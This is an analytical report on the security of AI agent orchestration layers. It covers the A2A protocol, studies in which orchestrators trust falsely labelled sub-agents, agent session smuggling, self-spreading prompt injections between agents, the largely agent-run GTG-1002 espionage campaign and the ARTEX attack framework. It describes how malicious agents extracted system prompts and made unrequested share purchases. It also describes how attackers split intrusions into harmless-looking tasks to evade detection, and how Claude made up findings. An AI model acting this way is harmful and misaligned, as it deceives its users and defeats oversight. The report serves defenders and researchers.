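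Each extra supplier also adds risk. If a company depends on 20 suppliers and each independently has a 1% chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is about 18%. An orchestration layer can quickly reach 20, since every hosted agent, MCP server and gateway counts, along with the packages they bring in.

Access is easier to cut off when one vendor holds the tokens for all its customers. Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke every customer's Drift tokens on a single day, whereas each company with postmark-mcp had to find and delete its own copy. PyPI removed the compromised LiteLLM versions, but they had already sent out secrets, so every affected company had to work out which credentials had been on its computers and replace them.

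## Messages between agents built by different companies

The companies hit by the Drift breach had given their tokens to a supplier. A company can also let other companies' agents send requests to its own agents, and must then judge the messages they send. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives these messages a common format so that one agent can delegate work to another, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools.

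Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it on 23 June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). IBM merged a similar protocol into A2A in August 2025. The first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026, and in August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

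By April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Some of them may not yet exchange agent messages with outsiders, but others do. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and that Tencent is connecting WeChat so that people can send messages and start calls through an assistant.

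### Cards and tasks

An agent that accepts outside work publishes an *Agent Card*, a file usually kept at a fixed address on its owner's website. The card gives the agent's name, description and skills, and the address for sending it requests. It can also specify how callers must log in.

The agent's owner writes its description, including its skills, which are free text. Other agents read these skills when deciding where to send work (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). A2A has no standard registry of agents and no fixed vocabulary for skills, so matching a job to an agent requires either a language model or the company's own rules. If a model does the matching, text written by an outsider can influence which agent gets the job.

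Suppose that Tarn Kettles delivers through Hollin Parcels, an invented courier with a claims agent of its own. Before refunding the cracked kettle, Tarn Kettles' orchestrator wants to know whether the parcel was damaged on the way:

1. The orchestrator fetches the claims agent's card and picks a type of connection that both sides support.
2. It gets a credential from Hollin Parcels by some route outside A2A, and includes it with every request.
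3. It sends its question. The claims agent can answer immediately or open a *task*, which has an identifying number and a status.
4. While it works, the claims agent updates the status. It can pause the task to ask for more information or for authorisation.
5. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it succeeds, the orchestrator receives a damage report.

Tarn Kettles never sees the claims agent's model, memory or tools. The designers of A2A intended this so that companies could cooperate without revealing how their systems work. But as a result, Tarn Kettles can't calculate the reach of its own agents. The set D(x), which contains everything that a component can cause to act, now includes agents at Hollin Parcels and perhaps at the courier's subcontractors, and Tarn Kettles doesn't know what any of them are allowed to do.

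### What A2A requires

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is strict about some protections and leaves others to each company:

| Protection | Status in the specification |
|---|---|
| Encrypting messages in live systems | Required |
| Authenticating every incoming request | Required, to the standard the agent's owner has declared |
| Checking that the caller may do what it asks | Required, under rules the owner chooses |
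| Checking the other server's certificate | Recommended |
| Signing an Agent Card | Optional |
| Verifying a signature before trusting a card | Recommended |

The card fields that declare how callers must log in are themselves optional, so the strength of authentication depends on the owner.

A signature protects a card against tampering. The owner puts the card's text into a standard form and uses a private key to compute a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect a change of even one character. Without this check, a forger could copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that the work and any data sent with it went to the forger.

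A valid signature on an agent's card doesn't establish that the signer deserves trust. A client may fetch the public key from an address given in the signature, so even an unknown company's card can have a valid signature. Ghumare advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

### Three questions about a message

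Suppose the claims agent messages Tarn Kettles' refund agent to report that the kettle broke in transit and request a £38 refund for the customer. Before paying, Tarn Kettles needs to know who sent the message, whether the sender is authorized to request a refund, and whether the content is safe to act on.

Authentication checks only who sent a request. If the request carries Hollin Parcels' valid credential, the sender is normally Hollin Parcels, but it could be someone who stole the credential, as happened with Drift.

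Authorisation determines whether the courier may ask for a refund. Tarn Kettles might accept damage reports from Hollin Parcels but not requests for payment. A2A requires the company to check authorisation but can't supply the policy, which depends on what Tarn Kettles has agreed with its courier. When Google donated A2A, it said it was still working towards further standards in areas including agent identity and delegated authority.

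A message's content can be dangerous even when the sender is genuine and authorized to send it. A damage report might quote a delivery note that a customer typed on the courier's website. If the note contains an injection, the claims agent may pass it on without detecting it, using a valid credential and the kind of report that Tarn Kettles has agreed to accept. The ServiceNow ticket attack also needed no false identity, unlike BodySnatcher.

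Under A2A, an agent that needs more authority partway through a task pauses and asks its client, which can pass the request up the chain, perhaps to a person. The specification recommends sending the resulting credential straight to the agent that needs it, because every agent along the chain could read a credential sent in the messages. Ghumare adds that pausing to ask must not count as permission, and that a credential granted during one pause must not be assumed to cover later messages.

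### How a label changes who gets the work

An orchestrator often has little information about the available agents beyond their labels. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much those labels matter.

In each of the researchers' 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator had four sub-agents and couldn't change any files itself, so it had to delegate. The researchers secretly gave one sub-agent a risky goal, such as carrying out the instructions in a malicious add-on, while the other three served the user. In some tasks, each sub-agent had a label that named its model, showed whether it was a top model or a cheaper one, or showed whether it belonged to the same family as the orchestrator. Some of these labels were false. The researchers ran the tasks on 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software and got 27,826 valid runs.

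Reversing the family labels had the largest effect. These figures come from the eight orchestrators that ran on OpenCode, one of the three software packages:

| Share of tasks in which... | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| the orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| the risky sub-agent received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| the risky sub-agent's response governed what was done | 18.1% | 25.3% |

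The false labels made the orchestrator nearly three times as likely to obtain the risky response, but made that response only about seven percentage points more likely to determine the action.

Mao and colleagues attribute the shift to the labels alone, which may be too strong. They used seven label settings, three kinds of risky goal and three rules for how many sub-agents to consult. Those combinations make up all 63 tasks in each scenario, so the researchers can't have tested each one with every mix of models. In the paper's side-by-side examples, the mix changes along with the label. Some of the increase may therefore come from the models.

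Even when another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator acted on the risky response in 72% of cases on average, with rates from 48% to 100% across the 16 systems. A language model scored the runs and agreed well, but not perfectly, with human experts on a sample of 96.

The researchers also tried proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine, using MiniMax-M3 on all three packages. The final-harm score rose on all three, from 17.6 to 24.1 on OpenCode and by less on the other two. Their explanation is that proof makes a label more persuasive, meaning that the orchestrator treated proof of identity as a reason to trust the advice. Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 scores, but the final-harm score still rose slightly on two of the three packages.

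These labels described models inside one system, and the study didn't test Agent Cards. It cites a separate benchmark, A2ASecBench, in which fake cards redirected agents' choices.

### A remote agent that abuses the conversation

In October 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated an attack on a financial assistant that could see a user's portfolio and buy shares. The assistant used A2A to ask a remote research assistant for market news. The research assistant was malicious and kept the conversation going instead of just returning the news.

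In one test, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its system prompt, its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In another, the research assistant added its own requests, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not requested, though the user still received the news. The researchers could see the extra exchanges in a developer's interface, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the final answer.

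Palo Alto Networks calls this *agent session smuggling*. Unlike a malicious document, whose text is fixed, a malicious agent can read each reply and adjust what it asks next. Follow-up questions aren't suspicious in themselves, since A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask for more information.

A signed card would not have stopped the attack, because the research assistant was the financial assistant's intended contact. A2A's rule about checking a caller's permissions applies to the agent that receives a task, but here the harmful requests went from that agent to the one that had assigned the task. The financial assistant needed a rule that an agent supplying news can't order a purchase.

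Palo Alto Networks found no flaw in A2A itself and thinks the attack could work with any protocol that retains earlier messages. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents. At the time, it had not seen the attack in real use. The two demonstrations don't show how often the attack succeeds. The company also sells products that defend against such attacks.

### Instructions that copy themselves

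An injected message can include an instruction to pass the same message on. An early experiment called Morris II showed such self-copying instructions in AI email assistants. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) then showed them spreading between the agents of a multi-agent system, much like a computer virus, even when the agents didn't share all their messages. The paper also proposed a defence called LLM Tagging, which significantly reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards.

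Tests on newer systems show that the problem persists. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on OpenClaw, whose agents often share chat channels with other people's agents. The attack begins with one message. An agent that accepts it saves the instructions among its standing rules, so they survive a restart, and then passes them to agents it meets.

Over 2,250 trials with five models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time. The rate was 82% when the instructions came in an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace. In longer tests, the instructions passed through as many as five agents in a row. The chains broke mainly because models reworded the text as they relayed it. A version of the attack adapted for Hermes Agent, a separately developed system, had a similar success rate.

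Zhang and colleagues ran these trials on isolated private networks with OpenClaw's default settings, so the figures don't show how far such instructions would travel among real companies. A simple model from the study of epidemics shows what the spread would depend on. Let *k* be the number of agents that an infected agent contacts, *q* the chance of infecting an unprotected one, and *s* the share of agents that are unprotected. The average number of new infections that each one causes is

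R = k × q × s

An outbreak tends to grow when R is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. At the measured rate of 63% and with no agents protected, two contacts per agent are enough for an outbreak to grow, because R is then 1.26. With ten contacts per agent, more than 84% of agents would need protection to bring R below 1. The calculation does not account for agents rewording the instructions, which would slow the spread, at least where they relay the instructions as text.

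OpenClaw can run an agent in a *sandbox*, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and this stopped the attack completely in the tests. But few, if any, of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

Limiting what agents can change may not be enough, because an agent may treat what it reads as an instruction. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which studies how worms spread across several platforms, reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing in these systems. Conventional security usually treats writing as the greater threat to integrity.

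Unlike the OpenClaw users, companies that use A2A can refuse messages from strangers, but this doesn't protect them from partners whose agents are already infected. If the claims agent at Hollin Parcels picked up malicious instructions, it would send them to Tarn Kettles with a valid credential.

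## The 2025 espionage campaign run largely by AI agents

Attackers can also build their own orchestration layer, with agents that carry out the break-ins. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming tool, and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

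The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but didn't name the victims. The group misused Anthropic's product as a customer and didn't break into Anthropic itself.

### The attackers' layer

The group's software had much the same parts as a company's orchestration layer. Claude acted as the orchestrator, splitting each attack into technical tasks that other instances of Claude carried out as sub-agents. MCP servers connected the agents to tools such as a web browser and network scanners. Conventional software tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one stage to the next and combined results from different sessions.

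Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers also use, and the group put its own programming effort into connecting them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified at a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

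In one victim's network, the agents identified databases and workflow orchestration platforms as high-value systems. Workflow orchestration platforms run automated jobs across a company's other systems, so, like AI orchestration layers, they often hold credentials for many of those systems.

### What the agents did and what people decided

| Stage | What the agents did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
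| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Little until the findings came back |
| Finding a way in | Looked for weaknesses, tested them and wrote up the results | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
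| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Nothing |

Anthropic gave rough timings for two of these stages. The agents spent one to four hours finding a way in and starting to explore the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Extracting data from a database took the agents two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes.

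In its summary of the campaign, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per attack. Six decisions for each of the 30 targets would total only 180, and the true number was probably lower because most of the attacks failed.

### What coordination added

The group used familiar techniques, and much of the campaign's novelty lay in how it combined them. The orchestration layer let agents work on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record for each, so a person could approve one break-in and turn to another while the agents carried on. If the agents need four hours for every ten minutes of a person's time, one person can keep about 24 attacks going (240 ÷ 10). This is an upper limit because it assumes that approvals never pile up and that nobody has to check the agents' work in more detail.

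The layer also kept track of each attack over several days. The group's agents wrote structured notes on the systems they had found, the credentials they had collected and the stage they had reached. Operators could therefore hand an attack to a colleague or resume it without reconstructing it. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams once it had collected the intelligence it wanted.

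Finally, the orchestrator split the work into tasks that each looked harmless on its own. A provider that judges requests one at a time can therefore miss the larger attack. Anthropic reported that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic tried to show how much this coordination mattered. They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They counted the attack techniques each account had used and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and scored 100. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues concluded that GTG-1002 stood out because of how it linked its techniques together.

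The count supports part of that conclusion, since a long list of techniques doesn't make an attacker dangerous. The score is weaker evidence because Anthropic designed it, and because it gives extra points for tools that can automate actions and for the harm an attacker does or could do. A group that broke into government agencies would score highly on harm however it organised the work.

The study helps show how unusual the campaign was. Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one system to another inside a victim's network.

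### What the 80–90% estimate measures

Anthropic's most quoted finding is that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work. The company based this figure on the pace, volume and pattern of the group's requests to Claude, but didn't publish the calculation or say what it counted as a unit of work. The figure refers to "tactical operations" in the full account, "the campaign" in the summary, and the campaign's tasks in Graham's testimony.

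The AI's share of the work can depend on whether it is measured in hours or in tasks. In Anthropic's two timed examples, the AI accounts for about 95–97% of the working time, if the shortest human times are paired with the shortest AI times and the longest with the longest. Its share of tasks could be lower, because a two-minute approval and a four-hour search would each count as one task.

Anthropic also couldn't see work the group did without Claude. People had to build the attack software, choose the targets and decide what to do with the stolen data, and some of that work probably left no trace in Anthropic's records. The estimate is therefore most informative about the work done through Claude.

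The difference between 80% and 90% is larger than it looks. If AI does a share *a* of the work and the rest takes people as long as before, the same people can do

1 / (1 − a)

times as much. That is five times as much at 80% and ten times at 90%. Graham's preliminary estimate, that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, fits the top of the range. But people also have to check what the AI produces. If checking takes a tenth as much effort as the whole job once did, the gain at 90% falls from ten times to five.

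By Anthropic's account, people supervised the AI even though it did most of the work. They chose every target and approved the move from reconnaissance to break-in, so every successful intrusion involved human decisions. US senators Hassan and Ernst gave a different impression when they wrote in a letter about the campaign that Claude had executed 80–90% of the operation "without any human involvement".

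Anthropic also overstated the speed of the attack. Its summary first claimed thousands of requests per second, but a day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. That is still too fast for someone typing, but conventional attack software can also reach that rate.

### Invented results

Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

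Like the models in Wang and Mannby's tests, an attacker's orchestrator could accept a sub-agent's false report and plan its next steps around an invented password. Anthropic didn't report whether this happened to GTG-1002 or how often Claude's findings were false, so it is hard to judge how much the errors slowed the group.

### How Anthropic responded

Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack activity it could confirm. An automated system flagged the activity, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved.

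Anthropic later improved the classifiers that flag suspicious cyber activity and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It can ban an account but can't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so if the group had already passed its access to other teams, the victims still had to find and close that access.

### Why researchers were sceptical

The most practical complaint was that Anthropic published no *indicators of compromise*, the traces that help other organisations recognise an attack, such as the addresses of the computers it came from. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders therefore couldn't check whether the group had attacked them too. A security specialist known as djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, objected that little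 of the information was verifiable. Anthropic also didn't name the open-source tools. The Stack contrasted this with a report from a month earlier by the security firm Volexity, which included indicators and said that another attacker had probably used language models.

Graham told Congress that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. This answers part of the complaint, but companies outside that group still had no indicators to search for in their records. Without the indicators, independent researchers also could not test Anthropic's account.

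Other critics questioned whether AI had made the attacks any better. In the Ars Technica article *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the researcher Kevin Beaumont said, "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here." The article compared AI to Metasploit, a toolkit that has automated parts of hacking for decades. It also asked whether the group would have had more success with traditional methods, since only a few of its attacks worked.

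Nobody can answer that without knowing how often a similar group succeeds without AI. A low success rate also matters less when each attempt takes little of an operator's time. Anthropic agrees that the techniques were old. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, called the attacks themselves trivial but worried that the AI had largely run the orchestration itself.

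Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and described the campaign as "a hybrid model", with AI coordinating the work under human direction. This fits Anthropic's own account of the approvals. She also thought that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. They could have done the scanning, but a script would be poorly suited to judging the value of unfamiliar documents or handling systems its author hadn't expected. Guru and colleagues report that Claude adapted to such systems, though this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

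Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would do what attackers wanted 90% of the time when other users had to put up with refusals and nonsense. His doubt was reasonable in 2025, but it is less convincing now that CodeWall's and Cathedral's agents have found ways into systems at McKinsey and Anthropic. Those cases make it less surprising that agents could do most of the work, though they don't confirm the figure for GTG-1002.

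Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta competed with Anthropic and released open models.

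Anthropic's account portrays Claude as powerful and dangerous, which helps the company sell the model and argue for its preferred policies. But Anthropic also had to admit that its safeguards had failed and that Claude had invented results, and both admissions reflect badly on the company. Its interests are a reason to seek outside evidence, but they don't show that the account is false.

Outside evidence would also help establish who was responsible. Graham said Anthropic based its high confidence in a link to the Chinese state on technical evidence from the group's infrastructure, its choice of targets and its working hours. The operators kept to the Chinese working day, took lunch breaks and stopped for national holidays, which suggests where they worked but does not establish who employed them.

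### What later evidence adds

MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attack techniques. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, describes the group as "likely China nexus", a more cautious attribution than Anthropic's, and lists more than 20 techniques. Defenders can check which of these their monitoring would detect. However, MITRE's notes on the techniques cite Anthropic's account, so the entry isn't independent confirmation.

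The ATT&CK catalogue also lacked identifiers for what was new in the campaign. Guru and colleagues found none for an AI that coordinates a whole attack or decides for itself where to go next in a network. An analyst who recorded only the listed techniques could make GTG-1002 look much like an ordinary intruder.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides better evidence. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and lone activists. Some attackers built their own frameworks, and others downloaded public ones.

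| Operator | Known scale | How it used agents |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | A lead agent divided work among many sub-agents, and shared records carried over between sessions |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | In one operation, over 2,100 sets of access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Agents did nearly all the work in that operation |
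| One French-speaking activist | 42 targets, with access to at least 14 | Sub-agents explored systems, reviewed code and checked findings |
| A Russian espionage operation | More than 20 organisations targeted | Agents did much of the work, while a person made each targeting decision |

The espionage group in the first row coordinated its work much as GTG-1002 did, with parallel sub-agents and a lasting record of the campaign. The activist's results suggest that such attacks no longer require a state's resources. One person got into a third of the organisations on the list and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform.

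Anthropic included indicators of compromise this time, and security experts largely applauded the publication, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). In July, Microsoft had described the same method of attacking hotel guests through their Wi-Fi, which gives part of the Russian case outside support. No comparable evidence has appeared for GTG-1002. The newer cases make Anthropic's 2025 account more plausible without confirming its details.

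They also don't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and Martin notes that it gave no overall figures for misuse. Guru and colleagues do report that the share of banned accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

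In the 2026 cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Agents let an attacker work faster and attack more targets, but the damage to any one victim depends on what the attacker can reach in that victim's systems.

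The attackers behind the 2026 intrusions used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of the intrusions involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, so restricting only the newest models would not have stopped them.

### Stolen keys for the attackers' agents

Attackers who run many agents need a lot of access to AI models, and some steal it. An API key lets a program use a model, and the provider bills the key's owner. The French-speaking activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. After breaking in, some ShinyHunters affiliates switched their agents to the victim's keys, which let them attack other organisations at the victim's expense, with the activity appearing under the victim's name.

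One Russian-speaking criminal got such keys through prompt injection. The criminal planted instructions in an AI company's automated evaluation system, which led it to disclose its credentials, including keys for several providers' models. The criminal then used the keys to continue attacking the company and others, and tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

The criminal's stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. But the theft of the keys was a real criminal use of prompt injection, unlike most of the attacks on companies' agents described so far. It also connects the two kinds of orchestration layer, since a company that leaves its model keys where an agent can access them may end up paying for an attacker's agents.

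## ARTEX and the spread of ready-made attack frameworks in 2026

GTG-1002 had to build its own software to coordinate Claude's sub-agents. By the summer of 2026, an attacker could download a similar program for free. The best known is ARTEX, a multi-agent tool for *penetration testing*, in which an organisation lets someone attack its systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. A developer released ARTEX in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but other people already had copies.

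CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses the term *agentic offensive framework* for software that coordinates AI agents to carry out the stages of a network intrusion. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. CISA and the FBI both refer to "super intelligence" agents, but the term is not a judgement of how capable the agents are. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that an executive order directs the FBI to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

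### How ARTEX works

The FBI described ARTEX on 13 November in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The user writes a goal in everyday language, ARTEX turns it into commands, and specialised agents run them, with little further help needed. A company's orchestration layer divides up work in much the same way.

ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects one. It works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled copies, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are capable and fairly cheap, and the FBI reports that they showed no observable guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing.

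Any provider would find that last problem hard to solve completely, because an authorised tester and a thief can send the same request, and a model usually can't check whether the sender has the target's permission.

ARTEX is also harder to stop than GTG-1002 was because its users can choose their model. Anthropic could ban that group's accounts, but an ARTEX user who loses access to one model can connect another, or run an open model on their own computer, where no provider can ban them.

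### Release and withdrawal

ARTEX's developer used the name Autumn-27 on GitHub. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) cites press reports that identify him as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Within ten weeks of its release, the tool had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub stars.

The developer said ARTEX was for authorised tests within agreed limits. Attackers ignored this within weeks of its release if the FBI's July date is right, or sooner if it came out in August, as Greig writes. On 8 October the developer posted a statement that malicious users had abused the tool. He denied responsibility for their crimes and took the code down.

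By then he could no longer withdraw it, because anyone who had downloaded ARTEX had all of its code and could publish it again. In November the FBI listed modified copies, versions adapted for particular languages or regions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Removing postmark-mcp from npm also left downloaded copies in place, but those all served one publisher, whereas a different attacker can use each copy of ARTEX.

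### What the console counts show

People control ARTEX through a console, and some leave theirs where anyone scanning the internet can find it. The security firm Censys had found more than 1,600 exposed consoles by early November. A later count by The Hacker News, which ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) summarises, found 8,427 in scans between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the developer withdrew the code.

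That is strong evidence that the withdrawal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading. It's weaker evidence that crime grew, because researchers and legitimate testers run ARTEX too. Many of them probably installed it in October and November to study a tool that had just become notorious.

The larger count covers almost six months, so it can include consoles that have since gone offline. If the scans identified consoles by their internet addresses, they could also have counted a console twice when its address changed. But scans miss any console behind a firewall, which is where a careful attacker would put it, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is probably much higher than 1,600.

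Neither count measures attacks. One console might sit unused while another runs a campaign against hundreds of organisations.

### South Korea and ConnectWise

The FBI reported that attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The attacks were financially motivated. Greig writes that these attacks and others on Japanese institutions caused national scandals in both countries.

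The FBI also reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-like) access in under three hours. This often-repeated figure describes only some cases and is not an average. It also seems to come from one investigation, since Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* applies it to attacks by a single group, Storm-0940.

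Microsoft named the group Storm-0940 and linked it to the Chinese state (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). The group's best-known target was ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service signs in to customers' Microsoft 365 systems with its own identities. Storm-0940 obtained these identities and used them against more than 2,250 *tenants*, each of which is one customer's separate part of Microsoft 365.

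In the 13 November version of the FBI's notice, the attack "enabled access to" those tenants, but in the text that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced six days later, it "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to them.

The evidence supports the later wording. Microsoft investigated the attack, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) and Tom's Hardware both describe its finding as attempted sign-ins. The confusion may have started with a sentence Kapko quotes from Microsoft's researchers, who wrote that the group used ARTEX to "reach" the tenants, which could mean getting in or only trying to, at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. At that rate, the group could have tried every tenant once in about 47 seconds.

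Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that Microsoft saw the attackers active in multiple ConnectWise customers' systems, so some attempts evidently worked. The figure of 2,250 therefore counts the tenants the group tried to enter, and it could have entered far fewer.

ConnectWise suspended the backup service. Its chief technology officer, David Raissipour, discussed the company's efforts to help its partners in *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack, M365 Update And Helping Thousands* (Haranas, 2026). The article puts the number of affected partners in the thousands, but this isn't a count of break-ins, since a partner could lose its backup service without an intruder entering its systems.

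The attack resembles the Drift breach in that one supplier's credentials opened a route to many customers. ARTEX let the group try that route on thousands of tenants very quickly, though it didn't create the underlying weakness.

ConnectWise was part of a wider effort. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft found that Storm-0940 had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, starting as early as September. ThreatRoundup reports that CrowdStrike linked an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a group it calls Vapor Panda, which also used ARTEX. The two campaigns may overlap, because security companies choose their own names for groups and see different parts of their activity, so it isn't safe to add their totals.

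### The European Commission

On 19 November the European Commission confirmed a cyberattack it had detected four weeks earlier. POLITICO had already reported the attack, in more detail than the Commission has given. The comparison below draws on *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026).

| | What the Commission confirmed | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|
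| Date | It detected the first signs on 22 October | |
| Tool | A publicly available AI tool, which it didn't name | ARTEX, according to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team |
| Services | It took several offline as a precaution | More than ten days of disruption to personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements |
| Data | No evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly | |
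| Motive | It knew of no ransom demand | |

The press account is plausible, since ARTEX is publicly available and was widely used at the time, but the Commission has not confirmed that the attackers used it. It is also unclear how much of the reported disruption the attackers caused directly. Payroll may have stopped because the Commission shut it down to protect it. That disruption would still be a result of the attack, but it wouldn't show that the attackers controlled the payroll system.

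*European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) overstates the Commission's position when it summarises the outcome as "no evidence of a data breach". Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said only that there was no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly, and the Commission had notified "affected individuals". Some people's data may therefore have been exposed. The investigation was still open when Regnier spoke.

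### Five cases in Switzerland

A week later Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers. Two of those three succeeded but caused no major disruption. Florian Schütz, the agency's director, gave the figures in a broadcast interview on 26 November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

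Two days earlier, the agency had written that the agents compromised the victims' systems in every case known at that point. Both statements would be correct if the agency learned of a failed attack in between, but it hasn't explained the change.

The Swiss agency named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only as examples of AI agent tools and didn't say which tools the attackers used. Some coverage of attacks like these nevertheless treats "AI agents" and "ARTEX" as the same thing. The agency hasn't named the victims, and nobody has established who was responsible.

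Four successes in five also can't be treated as a success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is more likely to notice and report an intruder who got in than one who failed. Many failed attempts may have gone unrecorded for every case the agency heard about.

The agency also reported that the number of AI attack tools freely reachable online had nearly doubled since October. Like the console counts, this figure measures the availability of tools rather than the number of attacks.

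### CyberStrikeAI and its 44 agents

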